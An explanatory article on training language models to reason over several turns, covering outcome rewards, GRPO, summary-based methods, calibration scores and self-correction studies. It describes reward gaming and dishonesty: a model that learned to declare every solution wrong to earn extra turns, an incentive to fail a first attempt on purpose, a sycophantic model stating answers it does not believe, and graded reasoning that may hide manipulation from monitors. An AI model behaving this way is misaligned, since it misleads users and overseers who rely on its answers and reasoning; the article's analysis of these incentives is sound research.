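# Language models that reason over several turns before answering: effects on accuracy, calibration and honesty

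## What happens in an episode with several turns of reasoning, and what is measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can answer a question at once or write out some reasoning first. Leading models now usually reason first, and many do so over several turns, where a turn is one separate generation by the model. Developers reinforce this behavior with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In much of this training, the program scores only the final answer and not the reasoning before it, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

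Whether longer reasoning makes a model's answer more truthful depends partly on what "truthful" means. The model may be right more often, but it may also state its wrong answers with more confidence or give answers it does not believe. An improvement in accuracy, calibration or honesty need not improve the other two.

The practice is about five years old. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write intermediate steps into a "scratchpad" before the answer, such as the carried digits in a long addition. A model that has to answer at once uses a fixed amount of computation, however hard the problem is, but with a scratchpad it can use more. The scratchpad raised their fine-tuned model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got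 similar gains from very large models without further training, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Reasoning placed after the answer did not help, and neither did a row of dots in place of reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which was trained to reason by reinforcement learning. It solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a US school mathematics competition, where the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Four months later DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described such training in detail. Its first model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same competition, and its reasoning grew longer although it was not rewarded for length. Since then, models have also begun to reason between uses of tools such as web search.

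### One question, from prompt to score

Suppose the question is who set up the Council of 500 in ancient Athens. The prompt contains the question and instructions to reason first, give one answer, and take at most four turns. In the first turn, the model writes that the council sounds like the work of Cleisthenes, but that Solon set up a council too. It ends the turn with a short note that the answer is probably Cleisthenes, but Solon is not yet ruled out. The second turn starts from the question and that note. The model writes that, according to tradition, Solon's council had 400 members. It then rules out Solon and gives "Cleisthenes" as its answer. A program compares this with the reference answer and returns 1. If the model had answered "Solon", or had used all four turns without answering, the program would have returned 0.

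An episode is the complete run, from the prompt until the model commits to an answer or reaches the turn limit. The trajectory is everything the model wrote during the episode, across both turns, and training treats it as a single unit.

This episode is fictional, but Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, recorded something close to it within a single generation. The answer to their question was also Cleisthenes, and their model was R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. They cut the reasoning short at each token in turn and required an immediate answer, known as a forced answer, along with a confidence. The answer was Cleisthenes every time, but the confidence changed a good deal. It rose when the model recalled the Council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected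 him. A score for correctness would have been 1 at every point and so would not have shown these changes.

### What goes by the name of "turn"

Papers use the word for several arrangements, which differ in what reaches the model between one generation and the next.

The fictional episode follows the design of Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*. Their model reasons for a while, writes a summary, and starts again with only the original question and its latest summary. It decides when to stop by writing a conclusion instead of another summary. In the examples used to teach it this format, a stretch of reasoning ran to at most about 6,000 tokens and a summary to about 1,000. No new information enters between turns, and much of the earlier reasoning is dropped. If the model leaves a doubt out of its summary, that doubt is lost unless the model thinks of it again.

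A turn can also be a new attempt at the problem, made with the earlier attempt in view. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, gave a small model up to eight tries at school mathematics problems. After each wrong try, the model received a fixed message that its response was incorrect or in the wrong form and that it should reflect and try again. Because the message reveals that the last answer failed, success on the second try is not self-correction in the strict sense, in which a model replaces its own wrong answer with a right one without outside help. Eight tries also solve more problems than one by chance alone, so Liu and colleagues compared the score from these tries with a second score that counts a problem as solved if any of eight independent attempts gets it right.

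A model with tools can gather new evidence between rounds of reasoning. It reasons, runs a search or a program, reads the result, and reasons again about what to do next. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, calls this interleaved thinking and counts the whole sequence as one assistant turn. Liu and colleagues also count it as one turn and call each round within it a "step". Under the definition used above, each generation is a separate turn.

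The terms matter less than whether the model receives new information between turns. If accuracy rises over four turns of searching, the search results may account for the whole gain. Resuming from summaries adds no new information, so any gain over four such turns must come from the model's own reasoning, which makes this setup the cleanest test of deliberation.

### What "private" can mean

Private reasoning is text that the model writes before its answer and that is not part of the answer. A developer may remove this text from what the model sees later, hide it from the user, or leave it out of the grading, and can do any of these without the others.

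Model generations differ in whether they keep the reasoning from past turns. For earlier Claude models, Anthropic's *Context windows* describes a system that removed this reasoning from the conversation given to the model, but kept reasoning while a cycle of tool use was still running. Claude Opus 4.5 and the models numbered 4.6 and higher keep the reasoning from past turns. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the newest models can build on earlier reasoning if the developer's software sends it back and leaves the preceding conversation unchanged. Changing models in mid-conversation can still make earlier reasoning unavailable. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1 and answers without it.

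Hiding the reasoning from users is a separate choice from withholding it from the model in later turns. OpenAI showed o1's users a summary of the reasoning and withheld the original. Anthropic also returns a summary, or on many models nothing unless the developer asks, but the full reasoning goes back to the model in later turns either way.

Researchers could read R1-Zero's reasoning, but DeepSeek's reward put no constraint on its content. The reward checked only the final answer and whether the reasoning was between the right markers. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek also graded some aspects of the reasoning. It added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese, and a safety score that covered the whole response, including the reasoning. The helpfulness score covered only the final part of the response.

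OpenAI said it kept user preferences and policy compliance out of the training of o1's reasoning because it hoped to monitor that text for signs of manipulation, among other things. A model under pressure to write acceptable reasoning might write only what was acceptable. However, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (CoT is short for chain of thought) reports that the scoring models had access to the reasoning in some training runs for recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic had made a similar mistake. A description of reasoning as "ungraded" is therefore best read as a statement of intent unless someone has checked.

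### How a score for the answer trains the reasoning

Training changes the reasoning even when only the answer is graded, because the answer's score is applied to every token that led up to it. An outcome reward is a training score that depends only on whether the committed answer is correct, normally 1 or 0. The most common method for updating the model from such scores is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that estimate by comparing the model's attempts with one another.

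The model answers the same question several times, say *G* times, with some randomness, so that the trajectories differ. Each trajectory *i* receives a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*. Its advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. DeepSeek used 16 trajectories per question. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answer "Cleisthenes" and the rest are wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right trajectory gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one trajectory were right, it would get about +3.87. Rare successes count for more. The algorithm then makes every token of a trajectory with positive advantage somewhat more probable, and every token of one with negative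 advantage less so, within limits that keep a single update from changing the model too much.

When all 16 trajectories are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, so the model learns from questions it gets right only some of the time.

Every token in a trajectory shares the same advantage, so training discourages sound inferences in trajectories that end badly and reinforces false steps in those that end well. Some right answers rest on bad reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led an older Google model to correct answers on school mathematics, and found that two had reached them by coincidence. Lucky answers are presumably more common with questions like the one about Athens, where a model may just guess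 a plausible name. In episodes of several turns, all the turns usually share one advantage too, though some methods assign rewards to turns more finely.

An outcome reward also does not depend on stated confidence. The correct answers "Cleisthenes, I'm certain" and "Cleisthenes, at a guess" both receive 1. A model that abstains, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know, receives 0, the same as for a wrong answer. Guessing can therefore never score lower than abstaining, and it sometimes scores higher. For this reason, some researchers have added stated confidence to the reward.

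### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Accuracy is the share of committed answers that are correct. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every value of *p*, the answers it gives with confidence *p* are correct with probability *p*. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Honesty is agreement between what the model says and what it believes, whether or not the belief is true.

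Accuracy, calibration and honesty can each fail while the other two hold. A model that answers 30 of 100 obscure questions correctly, and reports 30% confidence each time because that is its real estimate, is inaccurate but calibrated and honest. A model that gets 95 of 100 right but sincerely puts each answer at 60% is accurate and honest but badly calibrated. (Researchers worry mostly about the opposite fault, overconfidence, because it produces confident errors, which are wrong answers given with high stated confidence or no sign of doubt.) In a third case, a user suggests an answer to each of 100 questions and is right about 90 of them. The model believes a different answer every time, but to please the user it repeats the suggestion and says it is 90% sure. Its answers are accurate and its stated confidence matches how often they are right, but it is dishonest because it doesn't believe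 any of them.

Researchers usually measure calibration by asking the model how confident it is in its answer. Mei and colleagues had models give a number between 0 and 100 with each answer, while Yoon and colleagues had them choose among ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Researchers use three scores to compare this stated confidence with whether the answers were correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. Ten invented answers, five of them right, show how they work:

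| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 | 4 × 0.25 = 1.00 |
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 0.20 − 0 = 0.20 | 1 × 0.04 = 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.17. The Brier score is (1.65 + 1.00 + 0.04) / 10 = 0.269, and the two confident errors in the top row account for 60% of it.

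The last score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The ten answers above score 0.64.

These scores can rank models differently. A second model that also gets five of ten right, but gives 50% confidence every time, has a perfect ECE of 0. Its Brier score is 0.25, slightly better than the first model's. But its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust, while the first model's helps somewhat. A claim that longer reasoning "improves calibration" is therefore incomplete without the name of the score. Sample size also matters, since one lucky guess in a group of five answers shifts accuracy by 20 points. Yoon and colleagues drew 1,000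 questions from each of their datasets or subsets.

Honesty has no comparable formula. To find a gap between a model's statement and its belief, a researcher needs evidence of the belief other than the statement itself. The model's private reasoning is the obvious source, though an imperfect one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, collects cases in which the written steps diverge from the computation that produced the answer.

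## How does training reward turns of reasoning that are not graded themselves?

Training can improve earlier turns even though the score for the committed answer does not show which of them helped, because useful turns appear more often in episodes that end well. Suppose a model attempts the question about Athens 16 times and wrongly leans toward Solon in every first turn. In eight episodes it ends that turn with the note "probably Solon, but check Cleisthenes", and six of these end with the right answer. In the other eight it notes only "Solon", and two of these end with the right answer. Half of all the episodes are right, so each right one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The average advantage is +0.5 for episodes where the note expresses doubt and −0.5 for the others, so training makes the model more likely to note its doubt.

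Training also discourages the two better notes that came before a wrong answer, so it takes many episodes for the difference to show.

### A summary after every turn

The fictional episode about Athens borrowed its design from Yan and colleagues, who call their method InftyThink+. They trained their models in two stages.

In the first stage, the model learned the format by imitating examples, in which it would reason, summarize and finally conclude. To make them, Yan and colleagues split long reasoning traces from a public collection at paragraph breaks and had a separate model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, summarize the pieces in order. For each summary, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was given only the previous summary and the current piece, because the trained model would later have no more than that. Given the whole history, Qwen3-4B-Instruct might have included details that the trained model could only have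 made up. But it had no information about whether the reasoning would end in a right answer, so nothing in this stage favored summaries that lead to one.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with eight episodes per question. As in the episode about Athens, each new turn starts from only the question and the latest summary. An episode ends when the model writes a conclusion, when the software cannot find a valid summary in the model's output, or when the episode reaches the turn limit φ, which was five in the main experiments. Every turn of an episode gets the same advantage. The model is trained on each summary only in the turn where it wrote it, because the summary counts as input in the next turn and training skips input.

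### A price on extra turns

Yan and colleagues used two rewards. The task reward is an ordinary outcome reward of 1 or 0. The efficiency reward depends on the number of turns, *n*:

$$R_{\text{eff}} = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{\varphi}\right)^2$$

Some runs used the task reward alone, and others used the product of the two. With the product, a wrong answer scores 0 however quickly it comes, and a right answer always scores more than 0. For four invented episodes with φ = 5 (real groups had eight episodes), the mean reward is 0.75 with the task reward and 0.55 with the product.

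| Episode | Task reward | Advantage | Task × efficiency reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in 1 turn | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.14 |
| Right in 3 turns | 1 | +0.58 | 0.84 | +0.73 |
| Right in 5 turns | 1 | +0.58 | 0.36 | −0.48 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.39 |

With the product as the reward, training makes the five-turn episode less likely even though its answer is right, because its reward is below the group's mean. If the other three episodes had been wrong, its advantage would have been +1.73, the same as with the task reward alone, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. The penalty therefore acts mainly on questions that the model can also answer faster, and much less on those it can only answer slowly. If all four episodes are right, the task reward provides no signal, but the product still favors the quicker ones.

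The advantage also depends on the averaging. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues describe taking the mean and standard deviation over turns instead of episodes, so a five-turn episode counts five times. If the wrong episode had also lasted five turns, this averaging would give the slow right episode an advantage of about −0.06, which is almost neutral.

Steeper penalties were harmful. Under a linear penalty, 1 − (*n* − 1)/φ, a right answer in three turns scores 0.6 instead of 0.84. A model that always answers in one turn and is right more than 60% of the time then earns a higher average reward than a model that is always right in three turns. Under the quadratic penalty, it would have to be right more than 84% of the time. When Yan and colleagues tried the linear penalty, accuracy rose at first, then collapsed on all three mathematics tests near the end of training. A logarithmic penalty,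 which is steeper still, also did damage late in training. In both cases, the number of turns fell quickly and the task reward fell later.

The turn limit also affects how much extra turns reduce the reward. With φ = 10, a right answer in five turns scores 0.84 instead of 0.36. Models also tend to take more turns when the limit is higher. When trained on the task reward alone with limits of 3, 5 and 10, they settled at about two, three, and five to six turns, respectively. The limit of 3 gave the weakest results on the AIME.

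### What the training achieved

Yan and colleagues trained two small models this way. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is another model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and Qwen3-4B-Base had been trained only to predict text. For comparison, they trained the same models to reason in one long chain, also with a supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning (RL). The table gives averages over four tests: MATH500 (500 competition problems), the 2024 and 2025 AIME (30 problems each), and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

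| Model | Method | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL | Tokens per answer | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | One long chain | 41.7% | 47.3% | 14,500 | 149 |
| 1.5B | InftyThink+, task reward | 44.1% | 54.0% | 20,000 | 100 |
| 1.5B | InftyThink+, both rewards | 44.1% | 50.6% | 10,700 | 48 |
| 4B | One long chain | 53.8% | 57.1% | 13,600 | 535 |
| 4B | InftyThink+, task reward | 53.7% | 58.7% | 15,700 | 265 |
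| 4B | InftyThink+, both rewards | 53.7% | 56.7% | 10,300 | 155 |

For the 1.5B model, reinforcement learning on the task reward raised accuracy by almost 10 points with summaries (InftyThink+) and by less than 6 with one long chain. The difference was largest on the 2024 AIME, where InftyThink+ rose from 29.5% to 50.9% and the long chain from 26.7% to 38.8%. On GPQA Diamond, which is outside the mathematics used in training, InftyThink+ rose from 32.3% to 37.5%, while the long chain barely improved (29.4% to 29.8%). The efficiency reward reduced the accuracy gain but cut token use by almost half. For the 4B model, the gains were smaller, and the two methods ended only 1.6 points apart.

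InftyThink+ takes less time even when it writes more tokens. A model of this type compares each new token with all the earlier ones in its context, so the computation for a single chain grows roughly with the square of its length. Dropping the old reasoning keeps each turn short, which reduces the computation it needs.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning had improved the summaries themselves. Before it, replacing the 1.5B model's summaries with ones by Qwen3-4B-Instruct raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 29.5% to 32.4%. Afterward, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.4%, so the model now did better with its own summaries than with the larger model's. It had also learned when to summarize. Forcing a summary after every 5,000 tokens lowered accuracy on the same test by about 1 point before reinforcement learning and 2.5 points after it. These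 differences are small for a test of 30 problems, but after reinforcement learning both changes lowered accuracy on all three mathematics tests they tried.

A summary that works better for this model is not necessarily a fuller or fairer record of its reasoning. The shared advantage reinforces any text that helps the model reach the right answer, and a summary can help by leaving out a distracting alternative.

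Accuracy also rose with the number of turns that Yan and colleagues allowed at test time, quickly over the first few turns and then more slowly. Before reinforcement learning, it leveled off after fewer turns. Some of the rise must come from more episodes finishing rather than from later turns correcting earlier ones, because an episode that stops before its conclusion has no answer to grade.

### Carrying over the last tokens

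A model can also resume without a summary. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) introduced Delethink, in which the model reasons in chunks of 8,000 tokens. At the end of a chunk, the software keeps only the question, roughly the first hundred tokens of the first chunk and the last 4,000 tokens of the latest one. With at most five chunks, an episode can contain 24,000 tokens of reasoning. Training again uses an outcome reward, and all chunks share one advantage. Training therefore favors episodes in which the model happens to restate, near the end of a chunk, what it will need in the next.

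Delethink needs no supervised stage. Before any Delethink training, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B already did about as well under this procedure as in one long chain, so it produced enough right answers to reinforce. Larger models could also use the procedure without this training, but they lost accuracy on big crosswords, which require keeping track of many words already found.

InftyThink+ also spreads the advantage equally over all tokens in a group, whereas Delethink gives each episode equal weight and divides it among the episode's tokens. Under Delethink, a wrong episode of 24,000 tokens therefore discourages each of its tokens a third as much as a wrong episode of 8,000 tokens would.

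With the same 24,000-token training budget, Delethink scored higher than one long chain on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on HMMT, another student competition. It matched or slightly beat the long chain on science questions and programming. The difference in training time was bigger. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with an average of 94,000 tokens of reasoning would take one H100 graphics processor 7 months with Delethink and 27 months with a long chain. Delethink also kept improving with up to 128,000 tokens at test time, while the long chain stopped improving at about the length it had trained on.

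Yan and colleagues report higher AIME scores than Delethink with the same base model and training problems. But their training episodes could run to about 51,000 tokens, more than twice Delethink's limit, so the comparison does not show that summaries are better than leftover tokens.

### Several drafts, then one answer

In both of these methods the model commits to an answer only at the end, but in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) models write complete solutions in every round. In the simpler version, sequential refinement, the model receives its previous solution without the reasoning behind it and is told to treat that solution as unverified and improve on it. In Parallel-Distill-Refine (PDR), the model writes several drafts independently, then condenses them into a text of limited length, either a summary or a selection of the drafts. The next round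 starts from that text, and the last round produces a single answer.

PDR helped even without training. On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 76.9% with one long chain, 81.5% with sequential refinement and 86.7% with PDR. Each method had a budget of about 49,000 tokens, but this counts only the tokens on the path to the final answer, not the drafts that PDR discards.

Madaan and colleagues then trained a model with 8 billion parameters. Half of each training batch consisted of ordinary long chains, and the other half of single rounds of PDR, each with four drafts, a condensed text and one refined answer. They rewarded the refined answer, which the model wrote with the condensed text in its prompt. The PDR half therefore mostly teaches the model to use earlier drafts, and the ordinary half teaches it to solve problems from scratch.

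| Training of the 8B model | 2024 AIME, long chain | 2024 AIME, PDR | 2025 AIME, long chain | 2025 AIME, PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 67.5% | 75.8% | 59.6% | 65.8% |
| Half PDR | 69.6% | 79.2% | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| Ordinary RL, then PDR training | 70.0% | 80.8% | 61.3% | 70.4% |

On the 2024 AIME, using PDR raised scores more than training for it did. The model with ordinary training, which did not include PDR, gained 8.3 points when it used the procedure, and PDR training added another 3.3 to 5 points. The model in the last row also had more training in total, which may explain part of its lead.

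The condensed text can also carry mistakes forward. When Madaan and colleagues passed on only wrong drafts, accuracy fell sharply, and it fell further for o3-mini than for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also gave Gemini more drafts and an extra round on four AIME problems it usually missed. On two of them, 3 of the 32 first drafts were right. Gemini's success rate rose from 7 in 16 to 10 in 16 on one of these and stayed at 3 in 16 on the other. On the two problems with no right draft, it almost never succeeded with either amount of computation.

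### Do the extra tokens explain the gains?

Extra tokens may explain part of InftyThink+'s advantage over a single long chain, but not all of it. With the task reward alone, the 1.5B model led the long chain by almost 7 points but used 39% more tokens. With both rewards, it still led by 3.3 points and used 26% fewer tokens. The 4B model with both rewards used 24% fewer tokens than the long chain but scored half a point lower.

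The token limits in these tests were unequal. The long chain had to finish within about 32,000 tokens, while InftyThink+ could take ten turns of up to 8,000 each. But a higher limit might not have helped the long chain much. When Yan and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B without further training, it finished hardly any more problems with 64,000 tokens than with 48,000, and they suggest that it had begun to repeat itself.

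*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) separates the effect of the length of the reasoning from the effect of how much old text is in view. The same 1.5B model worked through lists of 64 unrelated multiplications in order, with 49,152 tokens for each list. Only the first answer to each multiplication counted, so going back to correct an answer could not help. When the model reasoned in one long chain, it got 46.9% right overall and almost none of the last few. When the software cut the reasoning every 2,048 tokens and kept only the last 256, the model got 74.0% right. When it kept a summary instead, the model got 72.9% right with summaries by an untrained model and 82.2% with summaries by a trained one.

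Most of that gain came from removing old text, not from the model reconsidering anything. The shorter context kept the model working as well as it had at the start. The same effect may explain part of what looks like better deliberation in small models. Larger models may benefit less from removing old text. With chunks of 16,000 tokens and no special training, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did almost as well under Delethink as in one long chain.

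Drafting in parallel made PDR faster than sequential refinement, but it didn't reduce the total number of tokens. With PDR, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.6% on the 2024 AIME using 442,000 tokens, 172,000 of them on the path to the answer. Sequential refinement reached 90.4% over 17 rounds, with all 442,000 tokens generated in sequence.

Other studies of summarizing models report higher accuracy but differ on whether reasoning gets shorter or longer. *ReSum* (2026) reports accuracy gains of 4% with trajectories 18.6% shorter. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) raised a 4B model's accuracy on HMMT problems from 40% to nearly 70%, but with 512,000 tokens per problem instead of 16,000.

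### Credit for a single turn

Cao and Xie object that a reward for the final answer doesn't isolate what a summary contributed. Methods that grade each turn separately avoid this problem.

Wu and colleagues reward the answer at each turn. Their model also reasons, summarizes and discards its reasoning, but each turn is a full attempt at the problem, so a program can check each turn's answer. They also store summaries and start new training attempts from them, so they don't have to run a long episode each time. This trains the model to reason well from a given summary.

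Cao and Xie train the summaries directly and need no correct answers. They use two models: a solver, which they leave unchanged, and a summarizer, which they train. The solver writes about 4,000 tokens of reasoning on a problem and then several possible continuations. The summarizer condenses the reasoning, and the software measures how much less likely each token *y<sub>i</sub>* of those continuations becomes when the solver sees the condensed version (the summary and the last few tokens) instead of the full text:

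$$\Delta_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid \text{condensed version}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid \text{full text})$$

Here π is the probability that the solver gives to the token. The summarizer loses reward wherever Δ is negative, and positive values count as zero. The reward gives more weight to tokens that are hard to predict from the end of the reasoning alone, because otherwise the summarizer would do best by copying the last few lines. With 32,000 tokens for the solver, this method beat one long chain in all nine settings that Cao and Xie tested, by up to 7.7 points.

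The choice of reward could affect calibration as well as accuracy. In the example that opened this section, training favored keeping a doubt because the first guess was wrong. If the first guess had been right, a note without the doubt would have scored at least as well, so an outcome reward would not have favored keeping it. Whether trained models drop such doubts is unknown. The studies of InftyThink+, Delethink and PDR measure accuracy and efficiency but do not report calibration or honesty. Cao and Xie's reward should in principle favor keeping a doubt that the solver would have returned to, whether or not the first guess was right, because leaving the doubt out makes a continuation that returns to it less likely.

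## Why do some trained models waste the extra turns or answer too early?

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so a model can earn it while using its turns poorly. It can repeat its first attempt in the second turn, or guess before it has enough evidence and get lucky. Researchers have found both habits in trained models and have changed the reward to discourage them.

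### A second attempt that repeats the first

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at competition mathematics problems. Between attempts, they told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error. They gave the same instruction whether the first attempt was right or wrong, so any improvement had to come from the model itself. Before the model was trained to self-correct, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

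The first approach taught revision by imitation, using pairs of a wrong solution and a right one. This raised accuracy by only 1.8 points between attempts. The model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's mistakes, but not at correcting the mistakes it made after training. Adding pairs in which both solutions were right made the model stop changing its answers.

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch, because the model practices on its own current mistakes. But when Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded the second attempt, both attempts improved and the gap between them did not grow. Before long, the model rarely changed its answer.

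Some trained models waste the extra turns because getting more first answers right and then copying them can earn as much reward on the training problems as revising wrong answers. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 problems right at first and then fixes five more, while another gets 65 right at first and copies its answers. Both score 65 on the second attempt. Copying is also easier to learn. The untrained model changed many more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, so copying alone would have raised its second-attempt score by 11 points. Once a model copies nearly everything, it produces few real revisions for training to reinforce.

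Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, while a strong penalty keeps first attempts close to those of the original model. Copying then earns no more than the original model's first-attempt accuracy, so the model has to revise to do better. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

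Here *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the four possible outcomes score as follows:

| First attempt → second attempt | *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Right → right | 2 | 0 | 2 |

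Without the bonus, fixing a wrong answer and spoiling a right one would both total 1.

### Does the bonus pay for failing on purpose?

In the table, a wrong attempt followed by a right one scores more than two right attempts. The total can be rearranged to show why:

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1) = (1-\alpha)\,r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

Whenever α is above 1, a right first attempt lowers the total reward. With α = 2, a model that can solve the problem would get a higher reward by failing first, as long as this lowered its chance of being right the second time by less than a third. It would then give a first answer that it did not believe, so the reward would reinforce dishonesty as well as a wasted turn.

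The method offers some protection against the incentive to fail the first attempt. Its first stage penalizes any large change in the first attempts, and its second stage keeps a weaker penalty of this kind on both attempts. How training assigns credit also matters. The bonus belongs to the second attempt, so the incentive arises only if the first attempt also gets credit for the second attempt's reward.

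None of this rules the strategy out, but the model does not seem to have adopted it. After training, first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus. Second-attempt accuracy was 64.4% with the full method, 62.6% without the bonus and 61.4% without the first stage. A model trained on single attempts fell from 61.8% to 59.4% when it had to revise its answers.

Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Training cut the share of problems on which the model did this from 15.8% to 1.4% (7 of the 500 test problems), while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8% (29 problems). Revision helped more in programming, where Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts after the same kind of training.

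A second turn is also worthwhile only if it helps more than a fresh attempt, which takes about as much compute. In tests by Kumar and colleagues with 32 solutions per mathematics problem, a majority vote over independent solutions gave a gain of 7.4 points. Using half of the 32 to revise the other half increased the gain to 10.5 points.

### Revising only after a failed check

*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to solve a problem, check its solution in writing and declare it right or wrong. The model writes a new solution only if it declared the first one wrong. Each correct solution earns a reward of 1, and so does each correct verdict. A model that always approves its first answer therefore misses the reward for the verdict whenever that answer is wrong.

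Two variations show which parts of this design matter. When Jiang and colleagues made the model revise every time, whatever its check had concluded, it quickly went back to repeating its answers. When they credited earlier turns with rewards from later ones, the model learned to declare every solution wrong, because doing so gave it another turn in which to earn reward, and this outweighed the reward for judging correctly. They therefore credit each turn only with its own reward, which would also remove the incentive to get the first answer wrong under SCoRe's bonus.

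The gains in final accuracy were small. The table compares three ways of training Qwen2.5 models, with results on MATH500 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and an average over four mathematics tests for the 7-billion-parameter model. The SCoRe results come from Jiang and colleagues' own version of the method.

| Training | 1.5B, first attempt | 1.5B, final answer | 7B, first attempt | 7B, final answer |
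|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain two-turn RL | 62.1% | 64.0% | 35.8% | 36.9% |
| SCoRe | 61.9% | 63.9% | 34.8% | 37.4% |
| PAG | 62.2% | 65.2% | 36.3% | 38.3% |

Training improved the 1.5B model's checks much more than its answers. The share of its wrong answers that it marked as wrong rose from 4% to 66%, but its final accuracy was just 3 points above its first-attempt accuracy. A model can detect an error without being able to correct it, and this one also rejected about 9% of its right answers. The better checks may still help users if the model reports a failed check instead of giving only a new guess.

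### Why two studies of "try again" disagree

A model may also repeat a wrong answer after being told that it was wrong. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on single attempts, then gave it five tries per problem and told it to try again after each failure. In about 70% of the cases where all five tries failed, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

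One explanation for the wasted turns is that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9, two independent attempts will agree at least 81% of the time. To do better than independent attempts, the model has to use the information that an earlier answer failed.

Their remedy is to train with the message included. The reward for a right answer shrinks the later it comes (it halves with each further turn in one version), much like the efficiency reward in InftyThink+. A penalty also grows with the share of repeated answers in the episode. This training raised the success rate over five tries by up to 14% compared with the model trained on single attempts. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, the rate rose from 79.7% to 88.5% on competition-style mathematics.

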